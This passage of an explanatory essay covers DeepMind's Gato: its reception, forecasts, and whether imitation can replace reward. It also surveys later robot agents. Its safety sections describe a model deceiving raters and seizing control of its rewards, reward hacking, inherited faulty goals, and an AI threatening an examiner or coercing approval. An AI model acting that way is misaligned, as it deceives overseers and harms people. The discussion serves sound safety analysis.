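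A Gato scaled up a thousandfold would have about 1.2 trillion weights and train on some 524 trillion tokens. One reader thought there was an even chance that such a network could adapt quickly to almost any problem on the scale of those it had trained on. He was 99.9% sure that nobody would build it, and 95% sure that nobody would build even a hundredfold version, because developers would need some other way of getting the training data. Another reader guessed that a thousandfold Gato might be enough to carry out AI research, though he was very unsure of the figure.

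The argument is weakest on data. GPT-3 learned from text that already existed, while most of Gato's control data came from agents DeepMind had first trained by reinforcement learning, so "pretraining alone" leaves out a resource-intensive step. The evidence on the effect of model size also comes only from tasks Gato was trained on, while the conclusion is about tasks for which there are no recorded demonstrations.

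### "The Game is Over"

Nando de Freitas, a research director at DeepMind and one of Gato's developers, made the strongest public claim. In a Twitter thread on 14 May 2022, two days after the paper came out, he wrote, "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" He was replying to an opinion piece in The Next Web that argued Gato was no step towards AGI.

De Freitas was more careful in the rest of the thread than in its opening. He listed the remaining work, including making models safer, more efficient and faster, with better memory, more kinds of input and innovative data. He thought that solving these problems would deliver AGI and that philosophy about symbols would not help. His list also includes "on/offline", which probably refers to learning from live interaction as well as from recordings. If so, even de Freitas was not claiming that prediction from a fixed dataset would be enough.

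DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, expressed a similar view more calmly that summer in *Demis Hassabis*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast. According to YouTube's automatic transcript, posted by the pseudonymous essayist gwern, he called Gato DeepMind's most general agent so far and described it as "pushing prediction to the maximum". He said it was just the beginning and that DeepMind was in the middle of scaling it up much further. He also said Gato predicts what will happen next, which is loosely put, since its loss covered only words and actions.

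Gwern had argued for years that scale would bring general abilities, and saw Gato as further confirmation. *Scaling hypothesis revisited* places it in a series of DeepMind and Google models that gained new capabilities through scaling. The essay mocks critics who had come to consider results from larger models too obvious to count as research.

Some readers went further. One writer, in an essay written hurriedly at a workshop and marked as low-confidence, called Gato an AGI below human level. The writer reasoned that DeepMind had chosen the tasks more or less incidentally and had barely optimised the design, so purpose-built successors should do far better. The writer predicted that by 2032 AI would have solved driving and customer-service chat, and robots would be good enough to work in homes and fast-food restaurants. The argument relied heavily on Gato's success at stacking unfamiliar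 shapes after ten demonstrations, which was poor evidence because a network pretrained only on stacking adapted better.

### The sceptics' replies

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus answered de Freitas at once. Marcus, in *The New Science of Alt Intelligence*, gave the name "Alt Intelligence" to the use of huge amounts of data, often records of human behaviour, as a substitute for intelligence. He had no objection to anyone pursuing it, and accepted that Gato did things across text, images and control that no earlier system had done. What he objected to was the confidence. Gato made mistakes that would have sent him to a neurologist if one of his children had made them regularly, and he saw the same kind of failure in every large model of the time. DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, could not reliably draw a red cube on top of a blue cube. (Gato's robot arm, as it happens, was putting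 red objects on blue ones about half the time.)

Marcus mainly argued that solving some problems with one strategy does not show that the strategy will solve all of them, particularly when the failures are of kinds that critics of neural networks had described in 1988. This is a fair reply to anyone who thought the game was over, but it gives no reason to expect scaling to stop working at any particular point. Marcus conceded as much when he wrote that scaling had not worked yet but might. His cube example is also out of date, since later image generators can draw the scene.

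DeepMind's staff disagreed about Gato. Marcus quoted Murray Shanahan, a senior scientist there, who saw very little in Gato to suggest that scale alone would lead to human-level generalisation. The Decoder's *Deepmind* also quotes him: "Maybe scaling is enough. Maybe." He was glad that the company was working in several directions.

The Next Web compared Gato to a games console that can store 600 different games. This is a popular version of the distillation objection, and it has the same strength. The article's test for general intelligence is less convincing because it requires a system to learn new things "without prior training", which would rule out people as well.

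A researcher on DeepMind's safety team was unimpressed for a different reason. He already believed that the algorithms of 2020 could lead to AI powerful enough to transform society, given enormous computing power, enough data and a lot of engineering. He therefore learned little from Gato and did not forecast such AI any sooner. He also doubted that single networks for everything were the likely route. Separate networks that each do one job well and call on one another as tools seemed to him far more useful economically.

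Another reader asked the researcher about a robot that could use everything it had learned from internet text and video to carry out a malicious order. He agreed that systems combining language, vision and robotics would come eventually. He argued that, for any task, a single network trained end to end beats a system assembled from separate parts once it has enough data, computing power and capacity. Harder tasks need more of all three. He expected single networks to take over one task after another as these resources grew, while people used assembled systems for harder tasks that had only just become feasible.

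His account fits Gato fairly well. One network learned to stack blocks about as well as a dedicated policy, but did much worse on Atari than a specialist of the same size. On his account, the dispute was also less sharp than it looked, because both sides expected general networks to win eventually. They disagreed mostly about when that would happen and whether dangerous systems would arrive first.

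### Did forecasters change their minds?

Some evidence with known dates comes from Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events. One of its questions asks when developers will announce a "weakly general" AI, meaning a single system that can, among other things, pass a form of Turing test, do well on the SAT (an American college entrance exam) and play video games. The forecasts below come from Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022) and from New Savanna's *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* (2022), a blog post its author kept updating with the latest figure.

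| When | Forecast for weakly general AI |
|---|---|
| Most of the year before April 2022 | the 2040s |
| Mid-April 2022 | 2033 |
| 21 April 2022 | 30 January 2032 |
| 19 June 2022 | 9 January 2029 |
| 3 July 2022 | 21 March 2029 |
| 9 December 2022 | 30 October 2027 |

The largest fall came before Gato appeared on 12 May. Astral Codex Ten linked that fall to DALL-E 2, PaLM and Chinchilla, a DeepMind study showing that developers had been training language models inefficiently. The forecast then dropped by another three years between 21 April and 19 June. Gato may well have contributed, especially since the question concerns a single system with several unlike skills. But in the same two months, DeepMind also released Flamingo, which answers questions about pictures, and another group showed that asking a language model to think step by step made it much better at reasoning.

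A non-technical guide to Gato, written soon after its release, credited it with moving the Metaculus date for a more demanding kind of AGI to 2035, about ten years earlier than before the announcement. Other evidence suggests that opinion was already moving. In Metaculus' *As of July 1 2022 when will top forecasters expect the first* (2020), 81 people predicted the date for AGI that the site's best forecasters would give in July 2022. When the question closed on 26 April, before Gato's release, the median answer was already May 2035. The crowd put three-quarters of its probability on dates later than June 2030, but that was the date the best forecasters gave. Again, several results could explain why they expected AGI noticeably sooner than the crowd had predicted.

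The figures also depend on who was forecasting. Leong (2022), in *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction*, reported on 12 April that the expected date of the first AGI had moved six years earlier, to 2036. Commenters noticed that the number of forecasters on the question had risen from 284 to 354 in a month. The newcomers may have expected AGI sooner, which could have moved the median earlier without anyone changing their view. Astral Codex Ten also raised the possibility of an information cascade, in which members of a small community become alarmed partly because others in it are.

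A year later, in the comments on Leong (2023), *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, Gwern wrote that the forecasts had begun to fall in about December 2021, and he could not think of a result from that month to explain it. He wrote that Gato would have been one of the candidates if the fall had begun in February or later. Another commenter thought the data were too noisy to identify a month. Gato did not start the fall, though it probably helped to continue it.

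### Between tool and agent

If a larger Gato would be a general agent, the small one should already be an agent, but it is only partly one. Unlike a tool that only responds to requests, it can send a robot 20 commands a second without anyone approving them. But an operator decides what it will do by connecting it to a particular game or giving it a demonstration as a prompt. Its weights are also fixed, so it learns nothing lasting from one episode to the next.

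One commenter argued that training by imitation made Gato less worrying than the paper's title suggested. An agent that pursues a goal can reason that a new step would help it reach that goal, and then adopt the step as a further goal. A capable agent might come to seek power or resources this way, since both are useful for almost any goal. Gato has no procedure for reasoning like this. It imitates the actions shown in its training examples for similar situations.

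Suppose someone puts a box on top of the key in Key-to-Door, a game in which the player scores a point by collecting a key and then reaching a door. A player that reasons about means and ends would work out that it has to move the box to get the key it needs for the door. Gato would move the box only if the recordings it was trained on led it to predict that an expert would do so in that situation.

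Many of the experts did not reason this way either. A policy trained with D4PG, the algorithm behind much of Gato's simulated robot data, also maps sensor readings directly to movements, without working through a chain of means and ends as it acts. DeepMind's safety researcher guessed that describing Gato as maximising something would be about as accurate as describing the specialised models that way. So the experts and Gato differ in how they can adapt to a new situation, rather than in whether they have goals. Further reinforcement could adapt the experts, while Gato would need new demonstrations.

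Gato's defenders replied that a transformer could learn to plan internally if planning helped it to predict, and that a network with fixed weights can still learn within its context, as GPT-3 had shown. Both points are true of transformers in general, but there is little evidence for them in Gato's case. It was never trained to predict the results of its actions, its context held only 1,024 tokens, and prompts did not help it with unfamiliar tasks. The critics contrasted Gato with Dreamer, an agent that practises inside its own learned simulation of the environment.

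*Simulators*, an essay published in September 2022 under the pseudonym janus, offered a better vocabulary for this dispute. It was mainly about GPT-3 and similar language models, which learn to continue any text plausibly and are scored in training only on the accuracy of their predictions. Such a model can continue a story about a ruthless general or a timid clerk without having either character's aims. Janus called the model a simulator and the characters it produces simulacra. A simulacrum can be an agent, with goals and plans, even when the simulator has no goals.

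Under this distinction, Gato's network is a predictor, and the player on the screen is an imitation of another agent, such as a Muesli agent trying to score in Breakout. The prompt or the game determines which player appears. This explains how Gato can behave purposefully in one game without carrying a purpose over to the next.

Gato does not fit this account perfectly. A language model writes both the character and the world around it, whereas Gato produces only the player's moves and an external environment supplies the rest. Gato's players are also much less varied than the people in a large body of text, because DeepMind filtered most of the recordings from simulated tasks to keep those close to each expert's best performance. A simulated character can also pursue an aim only while the context contains some sign of it, which for Gato could be a few seconds.

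Given Janus's distinction, Gato's lack of goals is also no reason for comfort, because a larger predictor trained on people who do reason from means to ends might imitate that reasoning well enough for the difference not to matter. The commenter who had stressed Gato's lack of goals accepted something close to this, but doubted that anyone could collect the data. To learn how people pursue an aim over decades, a network would need recordings of people doing things like founding a company or a religion. Recordings of AI researchers at work over weeks or months would be easier to get, though he doubted enough people would agree to make them. He expected a network trained on these to do useful research that was only weakly directed towards any larger goal.

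In their discussion of safety, Reed and colleagues raised a simpler danger, that a behaviour may carry over to the wrong context, such as fighting moves from an arcade game appearing elsewhere. They also warned that people may trust a system too much because it has a body. These risks are more relevant to a system like Gato than power-seeking is, since they require only that it copy the wrong example.

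### The larger version

DeepMind does not appear to have published the larger Gato that Hassabis mentioned, and its reasons are not public. Cost probably did not prevent a modest increase in size, since by the arithmetic above, training a network ten times the size on ten times the data would have cost about $5 million, less than half the estimate for PaLM. More plausible explanations are a shortage of suitable recordings and the time limit for computing each robot action, which the 1.2-billion-weight version already slightly exceeded. The prediction that Gato itself would become a general agent if DeepMind made it large enough has therefore never been tested directly in public.

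## Was Gato evidence that reward-driven training is unnecessary for broad competence?

Some people took Gato as evidence that reward was not the way to achieve broad competence. Supervised prediction had given one network a more varied set of skills than any earlier agent had, while agents that learned mainly from reward had stayed within one family of games or one simulated world. This conclusion would have been good news for people who worried about AI safety, because a system that only copies behaviour has no reward of its own to maximise or exploit.

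Hardly anyone seems to have argued outright in 2022 that Gato showed reward-driven training to be unnecessary for broad competence. Most people who leaned that way only implied it, for instance by saying that only scale was left to solve. Reed and colleagues came close when they hypothesised that a generally capable agent could come from scaling up data, computing power and model size while continually broadening the training data. But they also suggested closing the gap between Gato and its Atari experts by either using a larger network or replacing purely supervised training with offline RL.

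One early reader drew nearly the opposite lesson, pointing out that Gato had needed recordings of successful play, whereas the game-playing systems MuZero and OpenAI Five had learned by trial and error. It was unclear whether Gato could have reached a superhuman level from scratch, or could learn a new task without an expert to copy.

### Breadth on old tasks and on new ones

The argument's first premise, that Gato's breadth came from supervised prediction, is true only in a limited sense. Supervised training merged control skills into one network, but RL-trained experts had already learned most of them.

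The second premise, that no agent trained mainly by reward had matched Gato's range, was correct in May 2022. Reed and colleagues noted that RL had produced good multi-task networks only within single domains, such as Atari or DeepMind Lab. The same RL algorithm could already learn many different games, but with a new network trained from scratch for each.

DeepMind had practical reasons to train Gato by imitation. Training one network by RL on all of Gato's tasks would have meant running hundreds of simulated tasks and a real robot arm while the network learned, and balancing scores on very different scales. Imitation could use stored recordings instead. The lack of a reward-trained Gato in 2022 is therefore weak evidence about what reward-driven training can do.

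Eight months later, DeepMind published a better test. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) introduced AdA (Adaptive Agent), which learned by reinforcement in an extended version of XLand. Each task combines a game, a simulated 3D world and sometimes other players. The new version adds production rules, which transform objects when certain conditions are met. For example, a rule might turn two objects that touch into a third. Some tasks require the agent to experiment, others to use a tool or share the work with a partner.

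AdA attempts each task over one or more trials. The world resets between trials but AdA keeps its memory, so it can use what it learned in earlier trials to score better in later ones. Over a huge number of tasks, RL strengthens the ways of exploring and remembering that lead to higher scores. This is meta-reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from reward how to learn a new task quickly.

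DeepMind combined three components to make this work. A curriculum selected suitable tasks as the agent improved. A model-based RL algorithm, which also learns to predict the future, trained a network with a large attention-based memory. Distillation, which the first XLand agents had also used, made it practical to train bigger networks.

AdA adapted to tasks it had never practised about as quickly as people did, within minutes and without any change to its weights. It tried things out, kept what worked, and could also use a recorded first-person demonstration. Its performance improved with a larger network, a longer memory and a richer set of training tasks.

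Gato had shown almost none of this ability to adapt, and DeepMind had to fine-tune it for each new task. Gato's short context explains part of the difference. AdA's training also involved adapting throughout, while Gato trained mostly on short pieces of episodes by agents that were already expert at the task. An imitator trained on long recordings of agents improving at a task might learn to adapt too, so the comparison does not show that only reward can produce this ability.

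AdA was much narrower than Gato in other ways. It could not hold a conversation, play Atari or move a real robot arm, and all its tasks shared one simulator. "Broad competence" can mean having learned many unlike tasks, as Gato had, or being able to pick up many new tasks within a single world, as AdA could. Gato is decent evidence that a network can achieve the first kind of breadth without itself learning from reward. It provides very little evidence about the second kind, where the reward-trained AdA did far better.

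Even if both premises had been true, the conclusion would not follow. Researchers might have failed to build a broad agent with reward because they lacked computing power or varied enough environments. To show that reward is unnecessary, somebody would have to build a broad agent without using reward to train the experts it imitates.

### What forecasters assumed in 2022

Some people who thought carefully about advanced AI that year expected developers to use prediction, imitation and reward one after another. A clear example is Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, published in July, two months after Gato. It describes a fictional company, Magma, that trains a model called Alex to do scientific research on a computer. Alex sees an image of the screen and outputs a keystroke.

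Alex first learns to predict what comes next in text, video and other data. Magma then trains Alex to imitate what a person would do after a given sequence of observations, perhaps using screen captures and logged keystrokes from its employees' laptops. This stage is close to Gato's method, but with people as the experts. By the end, Alex does roughly the sorts of things a person would do at a computer. Magma next uses reinforcement learning to train Alex on a wide variety of difficult tasks, with rewards from sources such as human judgements, game scores and tests of its code.

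Cotra called this a baseline because each step had already worked in a leading system. She cited GPT-3, PaLM and DALL-E for prediction, and AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft player, for imitation before RL. She did not cite Gato in the main text or appendices of *Without specific countermeasures*. Gato would have been a natural example of the imitation stage, but leaving it out did not weaken her argument, because AlphaStar had already shown that a network could be trained first by imitation and then with reward.

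Her view of where general understanding comes from is fairly close to that of Gato's admirers. She wrote that game-playing systems like AlphaStar and OpenAI Five had arguably memorised large numbers of specific moves and low-level tactics, while language models responded fairly sensibly to unfamiliar instructions. She reasoned that a network can't predict many kinds of text very accurately by using crude statistics or memorising everything, so it has to learn deeper principles that also apply elsewhere. On this account, a predictor becomes broadly competent because its data is varied and it has to predict that data very accurately. Gato's data was varied, but most of it came from simulators, and its loss did not train it to predict what happened in them.

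But Cotra did not expect a company to stop at imitation. She assumed that Magma was racing to build the most powerful model it could and would not settle for, for example, a model that imitates people across many situations. Magma wants plans that its own researchers would not have thought of, and the RL stage rewards Alex for finding them. So in her forecast, a company could build a useful generalist without reward, but a company that wanted more than that would need reward, or at least be very tempted to use it.

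Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, compared the two routes in a blog post that December. He wrote that a few years earlier, AGI had seemed likely to come from RL agents trained from scratch in games. Such agents would have been trained to maximize simple scores and would have learned little about what people value. He thought language models were much easier to align because they already contained much knowledge about human values and did not pursue goals of their own by default. He still expected developers to train them further on human feedback.

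Gato falls between Leike's two types. DeepMind trained it like a language model, but only a small part of its data was text, and most of the behaviour it copied came from the score-seeking agents Leike was glad to have left behind. Any reassurance he took from language models' knowledge of people applies only weakly to Gato.

### The safety case for imitation

Cotra's report also gives a reason to avoid training with reward. If the people rating Alex's answers hold a mistaken belief, they reward an answer that agrees with them more than a true one, so RL strengthens Alex's tendency to agree with them. A capable model that understands its situation would get the most reward by looking honest and helpful wherever its raters can check and misleading them where they can't. Cotra called this "playing the training game". She expected that a model trained this way would eventually do better by taking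 control of its rewards than by earning them. In a later interview, 80,000 Hours recalled her expectation that models would get "schemier" as they got smarter, especially once RL came back into their training.

The appeal of imitation is easiest to see in the training updates. RL scales each change to the weights by $G-v$, the return minus the return the network had expected. If the network stumbles on a way to cheat, $G$ is high, the cheat becomes more likely, and the network gets more chances to refine it. Plain behaviour cloning has no such factor. Its update is

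$$\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(A_{\text{expert}}\mid S)$$

where $\pi_\theta(A_{\text{expert}}\mid S)$ is the probability that the network, with weights $\theta$, gives to the expert's action in state $S$. A cheat that no expert used earns the clone nothing, and training makes it less likely. The clone also has no rater to please.

The difference is real, but Gato's simulated control data had passed through a filter. Counting the discarded episodes as well, its update was

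$$\mathbf{1}[G\ge 0.8\,G^{*}]\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(A_{\text{expert}}\mid S)$$

where $G^{*}$ is the expert's best sustained return and the bracket equals 1 if the episode passed the threshold and 0 otherwise. This resembles the RL update, with a crude yes-or-no weight and somebody else's actions. RL repeats the process on whatever the network does next, while Gato went through it once, on a fixed set of recordings.

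In the discussion of Cotra's report, the commenter TurnTrout asked why a network shaped by reward should come to value reward at all. Cotra replied that she was agnostic about this and that her claim concerned behaviour. She expected training to favour models that work out how to get the most reward over models that always do the nice thing, whatever either kind wants. If TurnTrout's doubt is justified, many of the experts Gato imitated may not seek reward either, and the safety advantage of imitation is smaller than it first appears.

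### Does a clone inherit its expert's faults?

Suppose a bug in Key-to-Door gives 5 points to any player who walks into a corner of the empty room, while finishing the game properly still earns 1. An RL agent that finds the corner will soon visit it in every episode. Its best sustained return is then 5, so Gato's filter keeps only episodes that score at least 4 and discards every episode played as intended. A network trained on the remaining episodes copies the corner-walking as closely as it would copy good play, though it would never have found the bug by itself.

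If DeepMind fixed the bug, the RL agent could unlearn the habit through further practice, but the clone would keep visiting the corner until someone gave it new demonstrations.

An agent's aims are harder to trace than its habits. Cotra's appendices describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a gem in a maze. The gem was always yellow during training. When the researchers later offered the agent a choice, it went for yellow objects rather than gems. Suppose another agent were trained to imitate recordings of this one. If the recordings contained only yellow gems, seeking gems and seeking yellow things would produce the same moves, so the clone could learn either aim. It might even learn to seek gems, as the designers had wanted the original agent to do. If the recordings also included mazes where the gem wasn't yellow and something else was, the clone would learn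 to follow the colour.

Gato was closer to the second case in DeepMind Lab, because the expert there played many tasks it had never practised, and an agent's mistaken lessons tend to show on unfamiliar tasks. The return filter would not have removed a mistake that the expert made every time. Reed and colleagues did not report checking whether Gato inherited such mistakes.

In a more surprising case from 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues gave a language model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers became fonder of owls, although nothing in them referred to animals. Harmful dispositions spread the same way, even after the researchers filtered the data for suspicious content. The effect largely disappeared when the two models did not start from the same or closely matched weights. Gato shared neither its design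 nor its starting weights with its experts, so it probably did not pick up traits this way. The risk is greater when a company trains a new model on the output of a closely related one.

Imitation removes one source of danger, the network's search for ways to raise its score, but the network still learns any faults in the experts' recorded behavior. Imitation is an advantage if the experts are well behaved, or if people can check the recordings. Gato's dataset held 63 million control episodes, far too many for anyone to watch.

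Reed and colleagues thought that technical safety could become harder for agents that operate in many kinds of body, and that learning people's preferences would be especially important. They suggested extending alignment methods developed for language models. One work they cited for this was OpenAI's InstructGPT, which uses reinforcement learning on human ratings, so their proposal would bring reward back into training.

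### The case for reward in 2025

The most prominent recent argument for reward-driven training is a new essay by David Silver, who led RL research at DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, who helped found the field. Both also co-wrote *Reward is enough*. The Decoder connects the new essay to Sutton's 2019 "bitter lesson", that the biggest advances in AI have come from systems that learn for themselves with a lot of computing power, not from human insight built in by hand.

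In 2021, Silver and colleagues listed generalisation and imitation among the abilities that reward is enough to produce. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton accept that breadth has so far come mostly from human data. They write that training on this data has given language models "a sweeping level of generality", with one model able to write poetry and solve physics problems. They argue that agents will next reach superhuman ability by learning predominantly from their own experience.

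Silver and Sutton argue that progress from supervised learning on human data alone is slowing, according to TechTalks' *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?* (2025). They also argue that human data let developers skip parts of reinforcement learning that they will need again. A model that starts with human knowledge has less need to explore, and one that learns from human ratings has less need to estimate future outcomes itself. Silver and Sutton suspect that the field has "thrown out the baby with the bathwater". An agent whose rewards depend on a person's opinion of its plan can't easily discover a plan that the person underrates. They would rather base rewards on measured results. If a user wants to get fitter, for example, the reward could combine heart rate, sleep and steps walked, with the user's feedback adjusting the mix.

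"Welcome to the Era of Experience" cites AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that was trained on about 100,000 formal proofs by people and then generated 100 million more through RL, using a proof checker to test which were valid. This supports the paper's claim that AI can go beyond human data. But AlphaProof did not learn from reward alone, since it began with human proofs. Mathematics is also unusually well suited to RL because a program can check every proof.

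Silver has since left DeepMind to pursue the idea at his own company, Ineffable Intelligence. *Era of Experience* (2026) puts the company's first funding round at about a billion dollars, reportedly a record for a European startup.

None of this conflicts with Gato's results. Silver and Sutton could cite Gato as evidence that human-style supervised learning is good at combining existing skills in one network but bad at improving on them.

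The best reply to the forecast in "The Era of Experience" accepts most of it but disputes its safety. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes agrees that powerful future AI will in many ways have more in common with MuZero than with language models. He strongly disagrees that its designers already know, even in outline, how to make such a system follow instructions or care about people. In one example from the discussion around his essay, an AI is rewarded for how well its user does in a Spanish exam five years later. It could increase its reward by hiring good tutors, but also by collecting money and power in case they became useful, or by threatening the examiner.

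One commenter answered that human feedback would fix such cases. But if feedback is part of the reward, the AI can also raise its score by forcing the user to approve. Another commenter expected developers to fix most of these problems in situations they had experience with, leaving failures only in more extreme ones. In reply to a related objection, Byrnes said that people were generalising from RL methods that don't work very well, such as training on human ratings, to ones that would work as well as a human brain.

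This disagreement matters to anyone who hoped Gato had made reward unnecessary. An agent that imitates known experts is easier to predict than one that invents its own solutions, but Silver and Sutton see those inventions as the reason to build the agent. If they are right about where superhuman ability comes from, developers will have a strong incentive to give up the safety that imitation offers.

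## How far has imitation carried robots and game-playing agents since 2022?

Most of the broad robot and game-playing agents that followed Gato also began by learning to predict recorded actions. Their developers relied much more on recordings of people than Gato's did, and started from networks already trained on text and images from the web. Several teams then added reinforcement learning and published scores from before and after, so readers can see how well the agents performed with imitation alone.

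### The first successors

In 2022 Google researchers trained the Multi-Game Decision Transformer, a single network for dozens of Atari games, on recordings of agents that often played badly. In their comparison, return conditioning outperformed both behaviour cloning and conventional offline RL. *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (Szot, Mazoure and colleagues, 2024) lists the network's Atari score as 85% of expert performance and Gato's as 31%. The comparison is loose, because the two networks learned from different recordings and only Gato had to learn other domains as well. A version of Gato trained only on Atari also did much better than Gato, even though it used no return labels, so narrower training probably explains a good part of the gap.

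OpenAI's VPT (Video PreTraining, 2022) addressed the shortage of human demonstrations by using videos of people playing Minecraft. The videos didn't show which keys the players pressed, so OpenAI trained a separate network to infer them from successive frames and used it to label 70,000 hours of video, according to *NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla et al., 2026), a paper on a later game-playing agent. Imitating the players gave VPT basic skills, but it needed reinforcement learning to make the game's hardest items.

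Other projects extended Gato's approach but did not settle whether it needed reward. DeepMind's RoboCat (2023) applied the approach to robot arms and also trained on recordings of its own practice. Open X-Embodiment (2023) pooled existing datasets from many robotics laboratories, which gave later networks far more real robot data than Gato had. JAT (2024), the open model closest to Gato's design, came within a few points of its experts on a handful of easy tasks. JAT had no reinforcement stage, so it tested Gato's design again but did not test what reward could add.

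### One agent before and after reinforcement

Szot and colleagues, most of them at Apple, ran that test with GEA (Generalist Embodied Agent). They started from LLaVA-OneVision, an open 7-billion-weight model already trained on images and text, and first trained it to imitate 2.2 million episodes of robot control, navigation, video games and phone apps. All the episodes were successful, so this stage was filtered behaviour cloning, like most of Gato's control training.

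The resulting agent was capable but recovered poorly from its own mistakes. Szot and colleagues attributed this to the training data, since successful expert demonstrations rarely show how to recover from an error. In a second stage, they trained the agent in simulators with PPO, a standard RL algorithm, for 100 million steps. This RL training covered only three domains and used PopArt to handle their different reward scales. Alongside it, they continued imitation training on all domains at a lower weight.

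| What GEA was tested on | Imitation only | With reinforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Habitat Pick (a mobile robot picks up objects in unfamiliar simulated houses) | 60.5 | 82.5 |
| Procgen (16 video games) | 36.1 | 44.0 |
| LangR (planning how to rearrange a home from written instructions) | 15.5 | 50.0 |
| Average of all the other domains | 69.5 | 70.5 |

The figures are success rates, except Procgen's, which is a percentage of the expert's score. Reinforcement more than tripled the success rate in LangR and removed over half of the failures in Habitat Pick. In the domains where GEA had no reinforcement training, the average rose by one point, which Szot and colleagues attribute to the extra imitation training. Reinforcement therefore made the agent more reliable at the tasks it was used on, without noticeably affecting the others.

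Longer training alone might have produced some of these gains. Szot and colleagues tested this in Habitat Pick with a smaller version of GEA, which succeeded 57% of the time after imitation. Further training on 10,000 of its own successful episodes lowered its success rate, as did offline RL on 10,000 successes and failures. Only online RL with PPO raised it, to 83%. The amounts of practice were unequal, since PPO keeps collecting new episodes as the policy changes, but the result makes it unlikely that just any additional data would have raised the success rate.

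Reinforcement learning also depended on earlier imitation. When Szot and colleagues applied PPO directly to the pretrained network, without the imitation stage, the network performed worse than one trained by imitation alone.

GEA's Atari results indicate how little cloning improved over these years. For Atari, Szot and colleagues trained GEA on 286,000 recordings of RL agents playing the games and used no reinforcement. GEA scored 32.7% of expert performance, against Gato's 31%, although it had about six times as many weights and started with a network that could already process images.

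### Robots that practise after imitation

Since 2022, robotics developers have mostly worked with vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are pretrained image-and-text networks trained further to output robot movements. *RL Token* (2026) says large VLAs learn from tens of thousands of hours of human demonstrations. It adds that people struggle to give many good demonstrations of some tasks, especially high-precision ones, and that this limits how well the robot can do them.

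*Scaling by Diversified Experience for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) attributes the weakness of pure imitation to its training objective. The loss measures how closely the model matches the expert at each step, but success depends on the combined effect of hundreds of actions. Small errors therefore compound, as Ross and colleagues had warned in 2010. The paper also explains that robotics teams had been slow to turn to RL because a robot that explores may do something dangerous or lose skills it already had, particularly in delicate tasks, and because each attempt on a real machine takes time. The researchers kept training stable by drawing on similar examples from the original demonstrations.

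The most detailed comparison on real robots comes from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. In $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) started from a vision-language-action model (VLA) with a 4-billion-weight image-and-text network and a smaller network for generating movements. They trained it to fold laundry, make espresso and assemble cardboard boxes. The robot attempted a task, a person marked the attempt as a success or a failure, and an operator sometimes took over to correct a mistake, much as in DAgger.

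A second network, the value function, learns from these attempts to estimate how many steps remain until the task is finished. Each step costs 1 point and a failure costs a large fixed amount, so the value $V$ of a situation is roughly minus the number of steps left. Amin and colleagues then score each action by its advantage:

$$A_t=\sum_{i=t}^{t+N-1} r_i+V(o_{t+N})-V(o_t)$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward at step $i$, $o_t$ is what the robot observes at step $t$, and $N$ is the number of steps used to judge the action. Suppose the value function predicts that a shirt will take another 100 steps. If 50 steps later it predicts 30 more, the advantage is $-50-30+100=20$, so the robot gained time. If it predicts 70 more, the advantage is −20.

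The robot's network trains on both good and bad actions, each with a text label that marks its advantage as positive or negative. When the robot is working, the program always supplies the positive label. The method is similar to the Decision Transformer's, but the label describes a single action rather than the outcome of a whole episode. A good fold can therefore earn a positive label even if the robot later drops the shirt.

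On the two hardest tasks, making espresso and handling laundry with 11 types of clothing, practice more than doubled successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The final success rate was above 90% on every task except the varied laundry. One robot made espresso for 13 hours without stopping.

These gains are relative to a model that had already benefited from reward, because Amin and colleagues also used advantage labels in pretraining. They found that the pretrained model beat a purely supervised version, so the comparison probably understates the total effect of reward. However, on some tasks the final model had also learned from human corrections, which are a form of imitation.

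Two further experiments left out the corrections. In the first, the simpler laundry task with only T-shirts and shorts, the robots learned from 300 of their own attempts in each of two rounds. Their output per hour rose by 50%, and their success rate passed 90% after the first round. In the second, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with its collar facing up, from a starting position in which the earlier model often got it wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts, with no new demonstrations, it succeeded 97% of the time.

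Amin and colleagues also tried training on the same practice data with a method that copies high-advantage actions strongly and largely ignores the others, which is closer to the filter DeepMind used for Gato. This method reached a reasonable success rate on the simpler laundry task, but the robot worked more slowly and completed far fewer garments an hour.

*Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) gives exact success rates for one robot model after imitation and after reinforcement. The reinforcement used feedback from a world model, a network that predicts the results of actions.

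| Real-robot task | Imitation only | With reinforcement | $\pi_{0.5}$, no reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 22.0% | 68.0% | 56.7% |
| Duck | 95.0% | 100.0% | 85.0% |
| Push-T (pushing a T-shaped block) | 23.3% | 48.9% | 33.3% |
| Cup | 33.3% | 83.3% | 70.6% |
| Average | 43.4% | 75.1% | 61.4% |

Reinforcement added nearly 32 points on average, mostly on tasks where the imitator usually failed. $\pi_{0.5}$ (last column), an earlier Physical Intelligence model that did not use RL, beat the imitation-only version of the new model by 18 points. A better imitator can make up much of the difference, so a low score after imitation does not necessarily show how far imitation can go. Four tasks from one team are a small sample, but GEA, $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$ and this model differ in their robots, RL algorithms and sources of reward, and RL improved all three.

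### Whose behaviour do the agents copy now?

About 88% of Gato's control data came from agents trained by RL. For real robots, the data now comes largely from people. An operator moves the arm by remote control while the system records the movements. This method is slow and expensive, but it does not need a simulator or a reward.

In simulators, RL agents are still a common source of demonstrations because they are convenient. In GEA's training data, more than half of the episodes, 1.2 million, came from Open X-Embodiment's collection of data from 22 kinds of real robot. RL agents supplied 856,000 of the remaining million or so, about 86%, and scripts, route-finding programs and people supplied the rest. Two and a half years after Gato, researchers who wanted recordings of Atari or Procgen still trained an RL agent for each game to get them.

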